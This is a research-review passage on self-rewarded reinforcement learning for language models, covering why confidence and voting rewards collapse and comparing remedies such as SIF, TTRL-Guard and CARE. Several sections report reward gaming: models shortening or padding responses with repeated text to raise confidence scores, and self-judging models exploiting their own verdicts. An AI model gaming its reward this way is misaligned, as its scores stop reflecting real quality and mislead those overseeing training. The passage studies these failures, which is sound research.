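When training collapses depends heavily on the model. With voting, the Llama-3.1-8B base model collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 didn't collapse during its run. Larger models weren't more stable, as Qwen3-1.7B lasted longer than Qwen3-4B.

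### Shrinking, repeating and slow decline

The five rewards failed in three ways:

| Reward | What happened to the responses |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | They became very short |
| Token entropy; length-normalised log-probability | They filled up with repeated text |
| Self-certainty; majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly, without collapse in the first pass |

The first two patterns follow from the formulas. Shorter responses tend to have a higher total probability, and repetition can raise the average log-probability per token. For example, if a response averages −0.40 per token and the model adds an equally long stretch of repeated text averaging −0.02, the overall average rises to −0.21.

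The same reward can fail differently in other experiments, though. In Jin and colleagues' code experiments, token entropy and length-normalised log-probability made responses much shorter. Self-certainty can also fail quickly. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reports the run from the previous section in which self-certainty training reduced Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy to zero by step 80. This happened despite a KL penalty, which had kept self-certainty from collapsing in He and colleagues' tests, but the run also used three times their learning rate and a different version of the model.

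An example from the self-certainty training shows what the decline can look like. The model had to add up the divisors of 284 that are smaller than 284, then do the same with the total. At step 20, it listed 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142, which add up to 220, and went on to the right answer. At step 115, it worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list, checked the shorter list several times and got the problem wrong. Its average self-certainty had risen from 93.7 to 101.6.

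### Why accuracy falls instead of levelling off

The convergence theorem in He et al. implies that accuracy should settle at the ceiling described earlier, which was 55% in set A, rather than fall to zero, so something else must push it lower.

The gains may fade because the response with the highest confidence score isn't the most common one. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* uses a small constructed example to prove that accuracy can rise and then fall in this case. In the example, a model can start its response in three ways. The first start is common but wrong, and what follows it has low self-certainty. The second is correct, with moderate self-certainty. The third is wrong and very rare, but with extremely high self-certainty. Training multiplies the probabilities of the three starts by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), respectively, and rescales them. θ grows as training continues.

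| θ | Common and wrong | Correct | Rare and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The correct response becomes more common at first because training removes the unsure one. Later, a response that the model almost never gave at the start overtakes it. Self-certainty keeps rising while the correct response becomes less common. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often real models have such responses. It also doesn't apply to voting, where a rare answer can win only by chance.

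The other possibility is that problems interfere with each other because they share the model's weights.

### Fewer problems, less collapse

To study sharpening one problem at a time, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 steps each, with length-normalised log-probability as the reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct.

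When a model trains on several problems, an update on one can affect the others because they share the same weights. He et al. trained the same model by majority vote on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, each time for 600 steps of 32 problems. Accuracy held up with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, accuracy never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

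They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, and on 512 problems it was about twice that. Another, simpler reason may be that once all the rollouts to a problem agree, they get the same voting reward, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the problem stops affecting the model. With 32 problems, each one comes up 600 times, and the voting reward did approach its maximum. With 16,384, each comes up about once, so there are always problems whose rollouts still disagree. Confidence scores almost never tie, so with confidence rewards a problem keeps affecting the model even after its rollouts agree.

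Shared weights can also help. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong and trained on those answers. Accuracy on two other sets of problems still rose. This is encouraging for stability, but it also means that some of the gain did not depend on the vote being right, much as with the coin-toss rewards in the previous section.

In another test, voting took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model to 68.1% with single responses, when a vote among 1,024 responses from the untrained model had reached only 50.8%. That is above the ceiling that would apply if each problem were learned separately. (He and colleagues name the benchmark as AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues reported 40.2% for such a model on AIME, so the figures may belong to a different benchmark.)

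### A direction that all problems share

Ding explains why the number of problems matters. In the simplified model described earlier, with N problems and two possible answers to each, the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ is the problem's own parameter, v is the one that all problems share, and λ sets how strongly v affects each answer.

Majority voting pushes the model towards the answer that is already more likely on each problem. If each of the two answers leads on half the problems, their effects on v cancel. But sampling noise always leaves a small imbalance, which grows while the leading answer's probability is below about 0.79 on most problems. The imbalance shrinks once those probabilities have risen above that level.

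The outcome is therefore a race. Each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training, so with more problems each one takes longer to settle, while the shared parameter learns from all of them at once. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² · ln(F*/F))

where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the strength of the push when the leading answer has probability p, and F* ≈ 0.096 is its largest value. The 2.6 comes from fitting simulations. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.62, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. Above that number, the voting reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. Halving λ makes the critical number about four times as large.

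This fits He and colleagues' finding that collapse begins between 128 and 512 problems, though nobody has measured λ in a language model. It may also fit some of their failure patterns, since a habit of writing short or repetitive responses affects every problem.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. He trained it by majority vote for 100 passes, with seven training-set sizes and six seeds for each set-up. To remove the shared direction, he ran the network on the digits as given and with the two halves swapped, then subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any push that is the same for all inputs. With this change the network never collapsed, but it did when he added a shared push back in.

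The experiment shows that a shared push can cause collapse, which Ding defined as giving the same answer to more than three quarters of the problems. The subtraction forces the network to give opposite answers to a problem and its swapped version, so it rules out this kind of collapse by design, which makes the remedy less impressive than it sounds. Avoiding collapse also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Ding instead added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced, the network avoided giving a single answer but settled on a balanced pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

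His theory also underestimated the risk of collapse in the small Transformer. It predicted that one network that started out confident would not collapse, but 17 of its 42 runs did.

Ding and He et al. disagree less than their conclusions suggest. He et al. show that ordinary tuning doesn't prevent collapse, while Ding shows that a cause of collapse can be removed in a toy task where each question has a swapped version with the opposite correct answer. A letter of advice has no such version, so Ding's method can't be used there.

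### Comparing the whole range of self-certainty

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* proposes a remedy that needs no answer extraction, called SIF. It still uses self-certainty, but it no longer relies on a single average, which a few very sure tokens can raise:

1. The model writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A program sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty and averages ten windows of 100 tokens, spread from the surest tokens to the least sure.
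3. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips the prompt if all the rewards are equal.

The researchers trained three models on MATH for 115 steps, with one run each. The table gives average accuracy over twelve mathematics and science benchmarks. Except in the last row, each trained model is the version that did best on a validation set with answers.

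| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| GRPO with correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |
| SIF | 26.9 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| SIF, final version | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |

The last row matters most for tasks without answers. The final version of each model was at most 1.3 points worse than its best version, so not knowing when to stop training would have made little difference. When the researchers tried a simpler change to the reward, giving 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty, Qwen3-1.7B reached 75.9% on MATH at step 20 but ended at 6.1%. Discarding responses at random didn't prevent collapse either.

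SIF beat training on correct answers on both Qwen models, so part of its benefit probably comes from changes in length or format rather than from picking out correct responses. Its accuracy on the training problems also fell from 75.2% in the middle of the run to 71.1% at the end, though this was a much smaller drop than the one under plain self-certainty, from 68.6% to 24.6%. He and colleagues' most stable voting run lasted almost nine times as many steps before it collapsed, so SIF's 115 steps are too few to tell whether it would eventually collapse too.

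In a separate test, two 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained with SIF on the questions from seven benchmarks, without the answers. After 80 steps, both had improved on all seven.

### Correct answers that lose the vote

Average accuracy can also hide declines on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately while three models trained by majority vote on the same benchmarks used to test them. They trained for 30 passes on the larger benchmarks and 60 on AIME, and averaged the results over five runs.

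A problem counts as degraded if the model solved it at least half the time at the start and its success rate later fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counts as learned if its success rate rose from below 15% to at least 50%. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 53.8% of the problems were degraded and 0.2% were learned. Stronger models had fewer degraded problems, and with Qwen3-4B, 0.8% were degraded and 0.4% were learned.

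The Llama result conflicts with another score in the same paper, which has the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 43.9% to 52.1%. So many problems got worse, by an average of 63 points each, that accuracy at the end of training couldn't have been above about 45%. The 52.1% may come from earlier in training.

On AMC, a smaller set of competition problems, the same Llama model's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 31.3%, while 12.0% of the problems were degraded and 1.2% were learned. AMC has fewer than 128 problems, so training on a small set can preserve average accuracy even when performance on some problems gets worse.

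On many of the degraded problems, the right answer wins some of the early votes and then disappears. Lin and colleagues use the flip rate as a warning sign. It is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, so computing it takes no labels. The flip rate is high while two answers compete and drops once one wins, before accuracy visibly falls.

Their method, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes to voting:

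- It lowers the reward on a problem while its majority answer keeps changing.
- It gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It skips most updates on problems where two answers used to compete and one now dominates.

| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
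| Majority vote | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

The Llama model clearly got worse on 28.0% of MATH-500 problems, down from 60.2%. Both figures include problems it had solved less than half the time. A low flip rate can't show whether the winning answer is right, so the method penalises some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Lin and colleagues say the method works best when a model starts out solving between 30% and 70% of the problems.

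### Buying a few labels

If wrong votes cause the decline, correcting some of them should help. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong votes are the cause, using three Qwen3 models. Training on majority answers raised accuracy and then lowered it sharply, but training stayed stable when they left out every problem with a wrong majority answer. This is the most direct evidence that wrong votes drive the collapse, though leaving out those problems requires knowing the right answers.

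Their practical method, CARE, buys correct answers for 20% of the problems. Which 20% matters a great deal, because labels for randomly chosen problems didn't prevent collapse. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by how much it would change the GRPO advantages:

s = ‖A − Ã‖

Here A contains the advantages computed from the correct answer and Ã those computed from the vote. Suppose five of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer and one gives a different wrong answer. The vote gives the five an advantage of +0.77 and the others −1.29. The correct answer gives the two right rollouts +1.73 and the rest −0.58, so s is about 5.3. If none of the eight rollouts is right, all the correct advantages are zero and s is only 2.8. A label is therefore more useful when some rollouts are right but the vote is wrong.

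Computing s requires the label, so CARE trains two small classifiers to estimate it from the rollouts. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right, and the second predicts s for the doubtful problems. CARE keeps the majority answers that look reliable, requests labels where s is likely to be high, and drops the other problems. It did better than plain voting across several models on mathematics and logic problems, and closed much of the gap to training with all the labels.

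CARE users still have to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues define success as the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point in training, and finding that point takes more labels.

Ghimire and colleagues' *PRISM* also brings in outside information, by combining self-certainty with scores from a process reward model, which grades a response step by step. In their earlier test, this grader separated right from wrong responses much better than self-certainty did. Adding its scores should make training more stable, since they don't rise just because the model becomes more confident. But a grader of mathematical steps is no use for judging a letter of advice, so someone would have to train a new one on examples of good and bad advice.

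### Letting the model check its own work

He and colleagues place more hope in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 107 from 4, 7 and 25, for example, takes some searching, but checking that 25 × 4 + 7 equals 107 takes one line of arithmetic.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was valid, and that verdict was the reward. Both models became more accurate than when the reward was length-normalised log-probability. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the model learned to exploit its own judging, but their reliability recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising.

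The result depended on how well the model could follow instructions. The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and its accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but the model itself judges the answers, so the reward is only as reliable as the model's judgement. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, a model that judged its own responses against a checklist earned higher rewards while its instruction-following got worse. The arithmetic task probably explains the difference, because a small model can usually tell whether an expression equals 107. But checking advice that a drug is safe to stop takes about as much medical knowledge as giving it.

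### Training with nothing to extract

The best-supported ways to delay collapse mostly don't carry over to scientific code, advice or long-form writing.

| Remedy | What it needs | Can it be used on a letter of advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting with stable settings (He and colleagues) | Answers to count | Only with a way to group letters by meaning |
| At most 128 prompts (He and colleagues) | Tested with voting | Yes, but untested with confidence rewards |
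| Removing the shared direction (Ding) | A task in which swapping the inputs reverses the answer | No |
| SIF | Responses of at least 550 tokens | Yes, but untested |
| TTRL-Guard (Lin and colleagues) | Answers to count | Only with a way to group letters by meaning |
| Labels for 20% of problems (Wang and colleagues) | Answers to count, and correct answers to buy | No, not in its present form |
| Self-verification (He and colleagues) | A check that is easier than the task | Only for simple requirements |

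In He and colleagues' comparison, the two rewards that failed most slowly were majority voting and self-certainty. Majority voting in its usual form cannot be used where answers cannot be extracted, and self-certainty failed quickly in other experiments. SIF is the most promising candidate, but its developers tested it only on mathematics and science questions and list code among the areas for future work. It would ignore a good letter of 300 tokens, and it might favour letters full of stock phrases, which would score well in most of its ten windows.

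Monitoring is also harder. He et al. could anticipate the collapse because they compared the voting rewards with rewards based on the correct answers. Without correct answers, that comparison is impossible, and the collapse doesn't show in the voting reward itself, which keeps rising.

They also propose measuring how many steps a model lasts before collapse, as a quick test of how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. The test requires the correct answers, although they describe it as needing no labels, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards match the true ones. With the same fast-collapsing settings, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, so copying a stopping point from another model would be risky.

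Tracking the length of responses and the share of repeated text would reveal two of the three failure patterns without any labels. Neither measure would reveal a slow decline in correctness, and a change in length isn't always bad. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, shorter responses initially helped Qwen3 models finish within the length limit. The flip rate might work on free text if a second model grouped responses by meaning, but nobody seems to have tried this.

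Another option is to track accuracy on a related task that has answers, and stop training when it starts to fall. But this can miss damage to other tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, performance on code fell while accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

The remaining option is to use human graders. Suppose 70% of a model's letters are sound at one point in training and 60% are sound later. Experts would have to grade about 180 letters at each point for that drop to be twice its standard error. Checking five points would take 900 graded letters, and anyone who had those could also train the model directly on some of them.
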